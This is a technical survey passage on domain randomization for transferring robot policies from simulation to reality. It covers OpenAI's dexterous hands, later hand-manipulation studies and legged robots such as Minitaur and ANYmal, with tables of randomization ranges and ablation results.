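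| Randomized in training | Real success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7% |
| Irrelevant objects on the table | 8% |
| Lighting | 13% |
| Background | 15% |
| Camera position | 21% |
| Table height | 27% |
| Table height, camera position and background | 34% |
| All five | 38% |

The two spatial factors helped more than any of the three that change only how the scene looks. New wallpaper doesn't change the correct movement, but a higher table means the hand has to stop sooner, so the network must learn to connect what it sees with where it should move. Tobin's detector never had to learn this connection because its table height was fixed.

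Jin's team then compared drawing a factor once per episode with drawing it afresh for every camera frame. Fresh draws raised the average real-world success rate from 21 to 27 per cent for camera position and from 15 to 21 per cent for background, but by less than one point for lighting. They attribute the gain to the model no longer fitting to one static scene. The small number of demonstrations may also matter, because with one draw per episode, 100 demonstrations contain at most 100 backgrounds, far fewer than the 1,000 textures the earlier detector needed. Table height and the irrelevant objects stayed fixed within each episode, because changing the table's height during a reach would change the task.

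More realistic rendering also helped, although the gain was marginal beyond a medium setting. This is consistent with the corridor experiment, since a simulator can be both varied and realistic. Randomization was still useful with a stronger training method, reinforcement learning, which raised average real-world success from 5.6 to 33.4 per cent in an unvaried simulator and to 42.8 per cent in a randomized one.

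Widening a range eventually stops helping. In *AffordSim*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) had a real arm put a banana on a plate, with the banana's starting position varying within a 10 cm window. They widened the window used in training and added demonstrations in proportion to its area, so that the examples did not become sparser. Pi 0.5, a general-purpose vision-language-action model, succeeded in 10 per cent of trials after training with no variation, 30 per cent with a 10 cm window, 50 per cent with 20 cm and 40 per cent with 30 cm. The widest window used 2,700 demonstrations, against 1,200 for the 20 cm window. Each figure rests on ten trials, so the final drop amounts to one trial. It is safer to conclude that training on twice the real range helped and that the extra 1,500 demonstrations brought no further improvement.

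Adding a small amount of real data to randomized simulated data can still improve results considerably. Díez and Aznar (2026), in *Dual Variational Autoencoders for Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer in Low-Cost Robotic Navigation*, trained a network for a cheap indoor robot on 45,225 randomized simulated images and 4,556 real ones. It classified almost 91 per cent of real test images correctly, far more than networks trained on either set alone.

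### Noise, delay and lost readings

Sensors other than cameras usually give a few numbers, and engineers randomize the errors in those numbers. The cube system used a typical recipe. If $o_0$ is the true value, the policy receives

$$o = o_0\,n_0 + n_1 + n_2,$$

where $n_0$ is a random scale factor close to 1, $n_1$ is a random offset and $n_2$ is random jitter. The simulator draws $n_0$ and $n_1$ once per episode and $n_2$ at every step. Suppose a fingertip is 50 mm above the palm, the scale factor is 1.02 and the offset is −3 mm. The policy then reads about 48 mm for the whole episode, with some jitter around it. The fixed part imitates a badly calibrated sensor, and the changing part imitates electrical noise. As with the joint sensors on NVIDIA's hands, a policy with memory can average away only the jitter.

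Adding observation noise during training helped an earlier version of OpenAI's hand more when its sensing was less accurate. In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018) trained policies with and without this noise to turn a block to requested orientations, then counted how many turns in a row the real hand managed. When a motion-capture system tracked the block, leaving out the noise lowered the median from 13 turns to 8.5. When cameras tracked it, the median fell from 11.5 to 3.5. Motion capture is accurate to about 0.02 mm, while the camera network's errors on real images averaged 9 mm and 5°. Each median comes from only ten trials with a wide spread, and the best single run in the camera setup by a policy trained without noise reached 20 turns.

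Real readings also arrive late, and sometimes not at all. If a hand turns an object at 90° per second and the camera system takes 150 milliseconds to report, the policy receives an orientation 13.5° out of date. Motion-capture systems also lose track of markers, the small lights or reflectors they follow. The 2018 simulator imitated this by freezing a marker's reported position briefly from time to time, and whenever the marker came close to another marker or to the block. The second rule is more realistic than random loss because real markers tend to disappear when something is in front of them.

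A recent system puts most of these together. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning In-Hand Object Reaching to General 6D Poses*, trained a five-fingered hand to shift and turn a held object to a requested pose, meaning a position and orientation together. On the real hand, software estimates the object's pose from a depth camera and the policy acts 20 times a second. These are the ranges used in training:

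| Quantity | Range |
|---|---|
| Object size | 0.975 to 1.025 times standard |
| Object mass | 10 to 100 g |
| Object's resistance to turning (inertia) | 1 to 4 times standard, logarithmic scale |
| Center of mass | shifted by up to 5 mm along each axis |
| Friction | 0.5 to 2 times standard |
| Strength of the joint controllers' response | 0.5 to 2 times standard |
| Wrist orientation | any |
| External disturbances | standard deviation 6.67 m/s² (linear) and 133.33 rad/s² (turning) |
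| Chance of a disturbance at each step | 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 30, logarithmic scale |
| Error in joint angles | up to 0.02 radians either way |
| Error in object pose | standard deviation 10 mm per axis and 5°, with the angle capped at 15° |
| Delay in object pose | 0 to 3 steps (0 to 150 ms) |
| Lost pose readings | 3% of steps, with the last pose repeated |

At 20 steps a second, a 3 per cent loss rate means a missing reading about every 1.7 seconds. The simulator also computes the object's velocity from the corrupted poses instead of supplying the true one. If the 10 mm error were drawn anew at each step, an object at rest would appear to move at about 280 mm per second along each axis. A policy trained on the true velocity would learn to rely on a number that the real system cannot provide. Lin and colleagues' experiments isolate the effects of the starting grasps, the order of the training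 goals and the reward, so they don't show which rows of the table could be dropped.

### Leaving a sensor out

OpenAI's hand had touch sensors in its fingertips, and the 2018 team chose not to give their readings to the policy. Each sensor measures the pressure of a fluid inside a small balloon. This pressure rises with the force on the fingertip, but it also depends on temperature, atmospheric pressure and the shape of the surface being touched. A simulator can easily detect whether a finger is touching the block, but Andrychowicz and colleagues judged that it would be difficult to reproduce the real sensor's readings. They withheld the joint-angle sensors from the policy for similar reasons, although the hand's low-level motor controllers still used them.

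The team randomized everything else but left out the touch readings. Random noise works when the real error resembles one of the errors in training. The error in the touch readings depends on what the finger is doing, so simple noise of modest size would not cover it. Noise large enough to cover it would probably teach the policy to ignore the sensor, and leaving the sensor out has the same effect without the longer and harder training run.

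Without touch sensing, the policy has to infer contact from the motion of the fingertips and the block. That was acceptable for turning a block in view of several cameras, but would be worse for a task that depends on feeling an object slip. The decision to leave out touch was specific to that sensor and simulator, and one of NVIDIA's peg-inserting hands does use touch.

### What the designer has to know already

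Randomizing a feature trains the network to ignore it, so the designer must know beforehand that the task does not depend on it. Tobin's detector learned to find a cone of any color, but the same training would not work for a robot that had to sort red cones from blue ones. For the cube network, OpenAI shifted each material's hue only within a set radius, presumably because the sticker colors distinguish the faces.

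The cube's color obviously matters, but it is harder to tell whether a floor's shine does. Suppose a delivery robot crosses floors where 5 per cent of patches are wet, and all the wet patches and a tenth of the dry ones shine. The robot loses 100 points if it slips and 10 if it slows down, which prevents the slip. About a third of shiny patches are wet, so the best policy is to slow down on shiny patches, which loses about 1.5 points per patch, averaged over all patches.

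Suppose the designer wants the robot to cope with any floor and so randomizes shine and friction separately. Shiny floors in the simulator are then no more likely to be slippery than dull ones. If 5 per cent of patches are still slippery, the robot loses 5 points on average by going at full speed and 10 by slowing everywhere. The best policy in training therefore ignores shine, goes at full speed and slips on every wet patch.

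This failure is possible even with full coverage. The simulator does produce shiny, slippery floors, and shininess and friction both stay within their ranges, but the designer got the relationship between them wrong. Designers commonly draw parameters separately. In the cube system, for instance, ADR draws each one independently from its own range. This did no harm in a cage with one cube, but it would remove any warning sign that depends on two quantities being correlated.

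One fix is to randomize wetness first and use it to set both shine and friction. The network could then learn to use shine as a cue for friction, and randomizing the floor's color and pattern would still be harmless. But this requires the designer to know already that wet floors are shiny and slippery.

The wet floor is hypothetical, but the 2016 drone had a similar problem with a real reflection. After flying through an opening in a wall, it crashed into a glass door that reflected the corridor behind the drone. Sadeghi and Levine explain that the simulated corridors had no such doors. We can't tell from one crash whether the network had learned to ignore reflections or had never encountered one that mattered. Either way, the shine was the visible sign that what looked like an open corridor was a solid surface, and nothing in training had rewarded the network for noticing it.

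## Robot hands: turning a block, solving a cube, and later work

Turning an object inside one hand involves most of these sources of error at once. The fingers touch and release the object many times during each turn, and the forces on it change abruptly each time. Wang, Yadav and colleagues (2026), in *Aero Hand Open*, describe physics that switches between modes instead of changing smoothly. A fingertip that arrives a millimeter too high may miss an edge, so a small error in the simulator can produce a completely different movement. Cameras can show where the object is, though the fingers cover much of it, but they don't show how hard each finger presses or how close the object is to slipping.

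When a robot hand drops an object, the attempt is usually over, whereas an arm pushing a puck can correct a bad push. Researchers therefore often count how many requested turns a hand makes in a row before it fails. Small differences in reliability change this count a lot. A hand that completes each turn 75 per cent of the time typically makes two in a row before failing. At 95 per cent it has about an even chance of reaching 13, and at 99 per cent it has a 60 per cent chance of reaching 50.

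### OpenAI's block-turning hand

The 2018 system of Andrychowicz and colleagues used the Shadow Dexterous Hand, a commercial robot hand with 24 joints. Twenty motors in its base move the joints by pulling on 40 tendons. The hand had to turn a block on its palm to within 0.4 radians (about 23°) of a target orientation, after which it received a new target. A trial ended when the hand dropped the block, spent 80 seconds without reaching a target, or reached 50 targets.

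Every 80 milliseconds, the policy received the positions of the five fingertips and the block, and the rotation still needed to reach the target. It then chose one of 11 changes in angle for each joint it controlled. The reward at each step was the reduction in the angle between the block and its target, plus 5 points for reaching the target and minus 20 for dropping the block.

The simulator was a rough copy of the hand. It applied turning forces directly to the joints, while the real hand pulls on tendons that can go slack, and it treated the soft fingertips as rigid. Before randomizing anything, Andrychowicz and colleagues recorded a few minutes of finger movement on the real hand and adjusted the simulator's settings until its joints moved in nearly the same way. These fitted values became the centers of many of the random ranges. They found that the centers had to be physically reasonable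 even though the ranges were wide.

At the start of each episode, the simulator drew the following quantities and kept them fixed until the end:

| Quantity | Range |
|---|---|
| Block dimensions | 0.95 to 1.05 times standard |
| Masses of the block and the hand's segments | 0.5 to 1.5 times standard |
| Surface friction | 0.7 to 1.3 times standard |
| Joint damping | 0.3 to 3 times standard, logarithmic scale |
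| Strength of the motors' response | 0.75 to 1.5 times standard, logarithmic scale |
| Limits of each joint's movement | shifted, standard deviation 0.15 radians |
| Gravity, along each axis | shifted, standard deviation 0.4 m/s² |

A sideways pull of 0.4 m/s² has about the same effect as tilting the hand by 2°. The ranges for mass and friction are much narrower than those Peng's team used for the puck.

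The team also added several effects that the physics engine did not simulate, which it called "unmodeled effects". One was backlash, the slack in the tendons. When a real motor reverses, it has to take up the slack before the joint moves, so the simulator weakened each command until the motor had done so. In each episode, every motor also had a 50% chance of receiving all its commands 80 milliseconds late. The simulator added noise to the commands, occasionally hid fingertip markers, and gave the block small random pushes to stand in for unmodeled physics. Depending on the episode, the pushes came between once every thousand steps and once every ten.

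The policy was an LSTM network, so it could in principle work out the fixed values from the block's first movements. During training, the critic also received exact joint angles and speeds, which are hard to measure reliably on the real hand.

Training ran on 6,144 processor cores and eight graphics processors, which together produced about two years of simulated practice per hour. Without randomization, the policy learned to turn the block after about 3 simulated years, or an hour and a half of real time. With every randomization on, it needed about 100 simulated years, or 50 hours, to perform as well. Nearly all the computing therefore went into learning to cope with varied physics.

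In simulation, the finished policy reached a median of 50 targets in a row, the most the test allowed. On the real hand, the median was 13. Results varied widely across the ten real trials, which reached 50, 41, 29, 27, 14, 12, 6, 4, 4 and 1 targets.

### Which randomizations the hand needed

To find out which randomizations mattered, the team trained four more policies, each without one or more of them. They ran each policy ten times on the real hand, using motion capture to track the block, and alternated between policies so that wear on the hand would affect all of them.

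| Left out of training | Median targets in a row | Mean | Best of ten trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13 | 18.8 | 50 |
| Observation noise | 8.5 | 15.1 | 45 |
| Physics randomization | 2 | 3.5 | 7 |
| Unmodelled effects | 2 | 3.5 | 16 |
| All randomization | 0 | 1.1 | 6 |

If every turn had the same chance of success, a median of 13 would mean a failure in about one turn in twenty, and a median of 2 a failure in about one turn in four. Leaving out either the physics randomization or the unmodelled effects therefore made the hand roughly five times as likely to fail at each turn. Varying friction and mass, for example, did not make up for simulated motors that always responded promptly and without slack.

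The drop from leaving out observation noise, described earlier, is less certain than the larger drops. Six of the ten trials with full randomization beat the best trial of the policy trained without varied physics. But the table compares five individual policies and groups the randomizations broadly, so it doesn't show whether backlash, delay or random pushes mattered most.

Other objects transferred less well. After further training with an octagonal prism, the hand reached a median of 30 targets in simulation and 5 in reality. With a sphere it never managed more than a few in a row. The team suggested this might be because they had not randomized any of the settings that govern rolling, or because a rolling object is more sensitive to details such as the screw holes in the hand. Even the block sometimes got stuck when an edge caught in a screw hole, which the simulated hand did not have.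 The most common failure was dropping the object as the wrist tilted downward. When the team locked that joint and continued training, the median on the real hand rose to 28.5.

On the real hand, a policy without memory reached a median of 3.5 targets, against 13 for the LSTM, though the team ran these tests at different times and the hand may have changed in between. The two kinds of network had performed equally well in a simulator without randomization, so the extra benefit of memory probably came from handling variation. The team also had direct evidence of what the memory contained, which the puck experiment had lacked. After five seconds of simulated handling, they could use the LSTM's memory to predict correctly whether the block was larger or smaller than average in 80 per cent of cases.

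The result depended on the particular hand. When Akkaya and colleagues reran the 2018 policy for their 2019 paper, its median score fell from 13 to 2. The team had since put more rubber on the fingertips, changed a wrist pulley and moved some cables, so the hand presumably differed more from the simulators the policy had trained in. Randomization that is wide enough for a robot in one condition may therefore not be wide enough after ordinary maintenance.

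### The Rubik's cube

The 2019 system used the same type of hand to solve a Rubik's cube. An existing program worked out the moves, so the policy only had to carry them out. It did this by flipping the whole cube to bring a different face to the top and rotating the top face by 90°. It turned only the top face because the team had found that face far easier to turn than the others.

A Rubik's cube is much harder to simulate than a block. Its 26 visible pieces press against one another, and a face slightly out of line can lock the faces next to it. Akkaya and colleagues built a model from 26 rigid pieces that together could move in 66 independent ways. The simulated cube jammed too easily with perfectly square pieces, so the team shaved 1.4 mm off the edges. They matched the other settings only roughly to a real cube, then used automatic domain randomization to widen the ranges.

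In the 2018 simulator, the two end joints of a finger initially moved by about the same amount, but on the real hand the joint nearer the palm bends first. The team added a simulated tendon and pulleys to each finger to reproduce this, and performance improved significantly, so correcting a known error was still useful even with wide randomization.

Training for the cube took several months and used about 13,000 years of simulated experience, 130 times as much as for the block. It ran on 64 graphics processors and 920 machines with 32 cores each. The team kept changing the simulator, the algorithm and the network. To avoid starting over, they trained each new network to imitate the previous one.

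In each of ten trials per policy, the hand received a solved cube and had to scramble it with the same fixed sequence of 17 flips and 26 face rotations. This is as hard for the hand as solving the cube by the reverse sequence, and no one has to scramble the cube correctly before each trial. A "full" success meant completing all 43 steps, and a "half" success meant completing at least 22. The half sequence corresponds to a cube that needs 15 face rotations to solve. The full sequence is about as hard as the puzzle can get, since no position needs more than 26 quarter turns.

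| Policy | Source of face angles | Mean steps completed | Half sequence | Full sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-chosen ranges, two weeks of training | sensors in the cube | 1.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic ranges, two weeks | sensors in the cube | 3.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic ranges, months, earlier long run | sensors in the cube | 17.8 | 30% | 10% |
| Automatic ranges, months, best policy | sensors in the cube | 26.8 | 60% | 20% |
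| The same best policy | cameras | 12.8 | 20% | 0% |

The best result for a full scramble was two successes in ten, using a modified cube with sensors that reported the angle of each face. When cameras supplied the face angles as well as the cube's position, the hand never finished the sequence. The length of the sequence helps explain these low rates, since a hand that succeeded at 96 per cent of steps would finish all 43 only about one time in six.

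Only the first two rows compare randomization methods fairly, because those policies had the same training time and computing power. The later policies improved with both far more training and wider randomization ranges, so the table doesn't show how much each contributed.

### Gloves, straps and a toy giraffe

Akkaya and colleagues also tested the real hand under disturbances that training had not included. They put a rubber glove on it, tied some of its fingers together, covered the hand and cube with a blanket, and poked the cube with a pen and a plush giraffe. The hand still managed several flips and face rotations in every case.

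The team did not count successes or drops in these tests, so nobody knows how much worse the hand performed. It could sometimes keep going, though, in conditions that the simulator did not include. Some of these conditions resembled ones in training. The simulator varied friction and the shapes of objects, which a glove also changes, and it added random disturbances that a poke may resemble. The result with tied fingers is more surprising, because a policy that depended on one exact pattern of finger movements would have failed at once.

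The hand may have coped with the glove by moving cautiously enough to handle a wide range of friction, or it may have detected the new surface and adjusted. The videos don't show which, and the team studied the question separately in simulation.

### Adapting during a trial

If the policy learns about its surroundings during a trial, it should speed up as the trial goes on and slow down again when something changes. The team tested this with 10,000 simulated trials of 50 cube flips each. The first flip took about 1.6 seconds longer than later ones, which settled at around 4 seconds, and the hand dropped the cube most often at the start.

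This pattern alone would not show that the policy was learning. Trials with difficult physics tend to end early in a drop, so the remaining trials are easier and the average time per flip would fall even if the policy learned nothing. The team therefore averaged times only over trials that reached all 50 flips. They also disturbed the system in three different ways after the 10th and 30th flips.

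In one set of trials, they erased the LSTM's memory but changed nothing else about the policy, the cube or the hand. The next flip took longer, and then the times shortened again. This is the cleanest of the tests because the policy lost only what it had stored.

In another set of trials, Akkaya and colleagues kept the memory but drew new values for all the physical parameters. The policy slowed down again, and it was more likely to drop the cube than after a memory wipe. They suggest that it was still acting on stored information about the old physics. A wrong estimate can be worse than none, since a policy with no estimate of the friction may grip cautiously.

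The third disturbance was locking a randomly chosen joint. Failures rose sharply, then gradually declined as the policy adjusted. But the policy never did quite as well as in trials where the joint was locked from the start, and in those trials it never did as well as with an intact hand.

The team also trained small separate networks to predict, from the LSTM's memory, whether a physical parameter was above or below its average. At the start of a trial the predictions were close to chance. Accuracy soon rose above 80 per cent for the cube's size but stayed at 50 to 60 per cent for its mass. The policy that turned a plain block stored more information about mass, perhaps because it tossed the block around while the cube policy moved more deliberately. Predictions of size were also more accurate for policies trained with more variation.

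Another test divided the range of sizes into eight equal parts and estimated the probability that the size fell in each. The uncertainty dropped by about 0.9 bits over the first five seconds of handling, which is like narrowing eight equally likely sizes to a little over four, and then stopped falling. The policy apparently stored only a rough idea of the size, which may be all the task required.

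The slowdown after a memory wipe shows that the policy uses something stored in its memory, though not necessarily the size that can be read from it. Together the tests are good evidence of adaptation in simulation. The evidence from the real hand is much weaker. The team noticed that the hand seemed more likely to drop the cube early in a trial, and again after it had been stuck on one face for a while, when the policy's memory would contain little recent information about flips, but they didn't measure either effect.

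### Comparing methods on real hands

DeXtreme, published in 2023, continued this work by using domain randomization to train a policy for turning objects. A separate system estimated the object's position from camera images. DeXtreme has since become a standard point of comparison.

In *DexSim2Real*, Zeng, Ding and colleagues (2026) used a real four-fingered hand to compare several ways of choosing the randomization. One of their six tasks was to rotate a cube by 90° with the fingertips. They trained each method three times and ran 50 real trials per training run, with judges who didn't know which method they were watching. Every method trained in simulation used the same simulator and 48 hours of graphics-processor time.

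| Method | How it chooses the random values | Real success at rotating the cube |
|---|---|---|
| Plain randomization | ranges set by hand | 32.1% |
| Active domain randomization | training concentrates on the most informative settings | 42.5% |
| DeXtreme, as re-run by Zeng and colleagues | large-scale randomization | 52.6% |
| DrEureka | a language model proposes the ranges | 61.8% |
| DexSim2Real | a vision-language model scores simulated images for realism | 71.2% |

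Active domain randomization has the same initials as OpenAI's automatic method, but it works within fixed ranges and doesn't widen them.

The plain method succeeded 65.3 per cent of the time in simulation, but only about half as often on the real hand. DexSim2Real succeeded 81.4 per cent of the time in simulation and 71.2 per cent on the real hand. It uses GPT-4V, a model that takes images as input, to score how closely a simulated picture resembles real photographs. A search procedure then shifts the ranges toward settings with higher scores, while a second term in its objective rewards variety.

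The table makes the effect of the randomization look larger than it was, because DexSim2Real also had touch sensors, a different network and a training schedule that broke tasks into stages. A fairer comparison changes only the randomization: across all six tasks, the complete system averaged 78.2 per cent, and the same system with plain randomization averaged 65.8. A separate policy trained with plain randomization averaged 45.2. So about 12 points of the 33-point gap between the complete system and the separate policy came from the randomization method, and about 21 from everything else.

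Zeng and colleagues also replaced the realism scores with random numbers, and the average dropped to 67.1 per cent, which suggests that the scores contained useful information. It is less clear how they could help set the ranges for friction and mass, which the same procedure adjusted, because a still image shows very little about how slippery a cube is.

### Measuring the hand as well

The Shadow hand costs more than $100,000, but Wang and colleagues used a hand that costs $314 to build. Seven motors drive its 16 joints through cables, which a standard simulator would leave out. Wang and colleagues modelled each cable's path around its pulleys. For the four fingers, the simulated and real distances a cable travels between an open hand and a fist differed by at most 1.4 mm, out of about 44 mm. The model was much less accurate for the thumb, with errors of around 30 per cent on two of its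 cables.

They then trained a policy to rotate a cube, randomizing the simulator over fairly narrow ranges, such as 10 per cent either way for the masses of the hand's parts. The policy worked on the real hand with no further training, though they had to retune some constants that convert its outputs into motor commands. They report no success rate. In a recording, the cube made about one turn every 55 seconds, between a quarter and a fifth of its speed in simulation.

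Wang and colleagues report that the cube's friction and mass never varied in training, because another part of the code overwrote the random values. The friction of the fingertips did vary. The policy still transferred, so it apparently did not need the cube's properties to vary, given a carefully measured hand, a single cube and a slow, steady movement.

Pan, Coros and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary*, used touch sensing, which OpenAI had left out. They reduced the many readings from each fingertip sensor to one force and one point of contact, which a rigid-body simulator can also compute. Because the simulator's sideways forces were unreliable, they kept only the part of the force perpendicular to the surface. They also measured the sensors' delay and fitted the simulated motors to the real ones before randomizing.

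In Pan and colleagues' main test, a hand had to push pegs of six shapes into matching holes without vision. A policy using only joint angles succeeded in 43 per cent of 60 real trials. Adding an on/off touch signal from each sensor raised this to 53 per cent, a gain small enough to be chance. The new representation did better than both. They conclude that an on/off signal transfers reliably but discards information that precise tasks need.

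In *WM-Craftnet*, Yin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) combined randomization and system identification in another way to handle depth cameras. They corrupted the simulated depth images with noise and missing patches, as usual, but also trained a network to reproduce the clean image from the corrupted one, and the policy used that network's memory. When they trained the network to reproduce the corrupted image instead, the policy's total reward in simulation fell from 753 to 708.

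On a real hand with 22 joints, they also gave the cleaned-up depth images to an earlier method that had trouble with real cameras. The method improved on three objects it had trained with but still failed every trial with a new notched block, so poor images were evidently only one of its problems.

### Freezing the commands

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-level Dexterous Teleoperation*, found that one kind of randomization was crucial to success on their robot hands. In their system, TeleDexter, a human operator moves a hand and an object, and motion capture turns those movements into targets for the robot. The policy decides how the robot's fingers should push, slide and let go to reach those targets.

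Training used the usual variation in shapes, physics, forces, sensor noise and delay. It also used random action masking, which freezes the commands to randomly chosen joints for a random length of time. A frozen joint keeps following its last command while the others receive new ones. In an ordinary simulator, every joint gets its new command at the same instant, so a policy can learn a grip that works only if the thumb and index finger move exactly together. With masking, that grip often fails in training, so the policy has to find one that still works when a finger moves late. OpenAI's slow motors had a similar purpose, but each stayed slow for a whole episode and always by the same amount.

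The system completed 79 of 105 real trials (75 per cent) across seven tasks on a five-fingered hand. The tasks included replacing a light bulb and using a hammer, a brush and a screwdriver, and Li and colleagues wrapped the objects in bandage tape for extra grip. All the methods they compared it with averaged less than 10 per cent. When they removed only masking, success dropped substantially on the three tasks they tested, and they call masking critical for transfer. The experiment doesn't show whether a longer or more variable delay would have worked as well as masking.

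An operator chose the targets, so these rates are not directly comparable with those for OpenAI's hand. A closer match is a test in which a computer gave random targets to a four-fingered hand. The hand reached an average of 41 targets in a row with a cylinder and 12 with a rectangular block, against an average of 19 for OpenAI's hand with a block in 2018. The comparison is still rough, because the targets came from recorded human movements and the time limits differed. The results suggest that objects with corners are still difficult.

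The operator's successful runs also served as training data. Policies were trained to copy 50 demonstrations of each task and then ran without an operator. They installed a light bulb in 7 of 15 trials, drove nails in 11 and swept with a brush in 6.

Li and colleagues attribute the remaining failures of the operated hand mainly to effects missing from the simulator. Real motors give a little under load, and a finger that should lift off sometimes stays wedged against the object until the other fingers push the object out of the hand. The hand also has no touch input, so the policy can't distinguish whether a finger is pressing or sliding. In the hammer task, the hand drove the nails in on all 15 trials but reached the end of the task on only 10. Striking a nail could knock the hammer into a position from which the policy could not recover, and the hammer had never hit anything in training.

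## Legged robots: walking, running and balancing

Walking is a series of contacts with the ground, and a robot that misjudges one may fall. Engineers worked on four-legged robots first because they are easier to balance, and later used much the same methods for humanoids.

In the usual task, a person or a navigation program gives the robot a direction or speed, and the policy has to produce it without letting the body fall. The policy receives joint angles and speeds and the body's tilt and rate of turning, typically 100 to 400 times a second. It puts out a target angle $q^*$ for each joint, and a simple controller in the motor turns this into a torque:

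$$\tau = k_p\,(q^*-q)-k_d\,\dot q,$$

where $q$ is the joint's present angle, $\dot q$ is its speed, and $k_p$ and $k_d$ are constants. The joint then behaves like a damped spring. On the Unitree A1, a 12 kg robot dog, $k_p$ is 55 and $k_d$ is 0.8, so a target 0.2 radians ahead of a stationary joint produces 11 newton-meters. A policy can push hard on the ground by setting a target that the leg cannot reach.

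The formula assumes an ideal motor, but a real one delivers the torque late and sometimes not in full. A knee turning at 12 radians per second, the limit for ANYmal, moves 14° during a 20-millisecond delay, so each correction is meant for a position the leg has already left. Ground contact magnifies these errors, because a foot that lands slightly early takes weight that another leg should have carried. Outdoors, the ground may also slope, slide or sink.

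### Measuring the motors

In *Sim-to-Real*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2018) trained policies for the Minitaur, a small four-legged robot with eight motors. Training in a standard simulator produced a policy that walked slowly in simulation, but the real robot fell immediately when using it.

Before randomizing anything, the researchers took a Minitaur apart and weighed and measured the pieces. They also replaced the simulated motors, which assumed that torque rises in proportion to current. In a real motor, torque levels off as current increases, which explained why the real Minitaur often sank down or failed to lift its feet. To measure delay, they sent a motor a brief spike and measured the time until it moved. The delay was 3 milliseconds for the motor's own controller and usually 15 to 19 milliseconds for the computer running the policy.

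They then randomized around these measurements. Mass varied by up to 20 per cent either way, and inertia, which they had only estimated, by up to 50 per cent. Delay ranged from 0 to 40 milliseconds, floor friction from 0.5 to 1.25, and battery voltage from 14 to 16.8 volts. Every 1.2 seconds, the simulator also pushed the body in a random direction with a force of 130 to 220 newtons for 0.06 seconds, so that the policy had to learn to recover its balance.

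Random pushes and random physical parameters had similar effects on the trained policies. This makes sense because a wrong parameter acts much like an extra force. For example, if the real robot is 1 kg heavier than the simulated one, the difference acts like a steady downward pull of about 10 newtons.

Tan and colleagues tested whether random pushes could make up for a poor simulator by training three groups of trotting policies. The first used the standard simulator, the second added the pushes, and the third combined the pushes with the improved motor model and delay. In each group, they trained 100 policies and ran the three best on the real Minitaur robot, three times each. All the chosen policies did well in simulation, but only those from the improved simulator did well on the robot. Leaving out either the motor model or the delay produced policies that failed on the robot.

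Randomization still helped once the simulator was good enough. It lowered the average return in simulation but narrowed the reality gap. The best combination was randomization with a policy that received only four numbers, the body's tilt and turning rate in each of two directions. In all nine runs of the three best policies from this combination, the Minitaur trotted more than 3 meters and stayed upright for the full six seconds or so. It galloped at 1.18 meters per second, against 1.34 in simulation.

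Tan's team could write a formula for the Minitaur's motors because the motors drive the legs directly. ANYmal's motors act through gears and a spring, and a hand-built model of them has nearly a hundred parameters. *Learning agile and dynamic motor skills for legged robots* reports that the ANYmal team tuned such a model for more than a week without much success. They then trained a small neural network to predict each joint's torque from the joint's speed and its distance from the target angle, both measured at the current moment and 10 and 20 milliseconds earlier. Collecting the training data took less than four minutes. The robot moved its feet up and down at many speeds while somebody disturbed it by hand, and its twelve identical joints, each recorded 400 times a second, produced more than a million samples.

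The network's average error on recordings it had not trained on was 0.74 newton-meters, compared with 3.55 for an ideal motor model, which assumes that motors carry out commands instantly. The team then used the network to simulate the robot's motors and trained policies in the same way with the network, the hand-built model and the ideal model. The real robot fell before completing a single step when it ran the policies trained with either the hand-built or the ideal model.

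All three had trained with the randomization described earlier, in which the masses of the robot's parts varied by up to 15 per cent and their centers of mass by up to 2 cm. Varying the body therefore did not make up for inaccurately simulated motors. The experiment does not show whether varying the motors very widely would have worked.

Trained with the learned motor model, ANYmal ran at 1.5 meters per second, a quarter faster than its previous record. A separate policy got it back on its feet from all nine fallen positions the team tried, including one almost upside down. The policies kept working for more than three months, while the robot gained about 2 kg and received a drive with a spring three times as stiff. OpenAI's block-turning policy had lost most of its ability after changes to the robot hand. ANYmal had so far walked only on flat ground, however.

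### Mud, moss and a policy trained on hard ground

Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues (*Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*, 2020) ran ANYmal outdoors with a policy that used no camera. Its only sensor input was the last two seconds of readings from the robot's own joints and motion. They trained the policy to copy a teacher policy that was given the exact shape of the ground.

The simulated ground consisted of rigid hills, steps and stairs, with no surfaces that sank or crumbled and nothing that could tangle the robot's legs. As the policy improved, the training procedure adjusted the terrain to keep the robot's success rate at crossing it between 50 and 90 per cent. Lee and colleagues also randomized the friction under the feet, applied random forces, added sensor noise and used a learned motor model like the earlier one.

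The real robot nevertheless walked through mud, snow, loose rubble, running water and thick vegetation with no further training. It never failed in a damp forest, where the team's earlier controller often did. The speeds and energy use were as follows, with energy measured as the motors' mechanical work per unit of weight and distance.

| Terrain | Speed, learned policy | Speed, earlier controller | Energy, learned policy | Energy, earlier controller |
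|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moss | 0.45 m/s | 0.20 m/s | 0.42 | 0.63 |
| Mud | 0.34 m/s | 0.20 m/s | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Vegetation | 0.25 m/s | no result | 1.23 | no result |

These figures overstate the earlier controller's performance because they exclude the times it fell and a person had to set it upright. The learned policy also controlled two robots through four one-hour missions in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, an underground robotics contest, without a failure. The team did not measure the robot's speed on snow, so the only evidence there is that it kept walking.

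By the strict definition, mud is a structural mismatch. No value of friction, mass or delay makes a rigid simulated floor sink under a foot or hold on to it. It is therefore surprising that the policy coped, and the likely explanation lies in how the ground affects a robot. The robot's motion follows

$$M(q)\,\ddot q+h(q,\dot q)=\tau+J(q)^{\top}F,$$

where $q$ now stands for the position of the whole body, $M$ is its inertia, and $h$ collects gravity and the effects of speed. The motors contribute $\tau$. Everything that touches the robot contributes $F$, a set of forces that the matrix $J$ translates into their effects on the joints and body. Mud, snow and weeds enter the equation only through $F$. A policy without a camera cannot tell one material from another except by the motion that results.

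If a foot moving down at 0.4 meters per second sinks 4 cm into mud, it finds support a tenth of a second late, just as it would in a rigid hollow 4 cm deep. Training included many such steps and hollows. A foot that slides in mud resembles one on a low-friction floor, and stems dragging on the legs resemble the random forces used in training. Mud that clings to a foot is like a step edge that catches it, and the policy had learned a response to that. After a front foot hit a step, the policy lifted that foot as high as 22.5 cm on its next swing, compared with about 13 cm on flat ground. Nobody had programmed this reflex, which also worked when the obstacle hit the shin.

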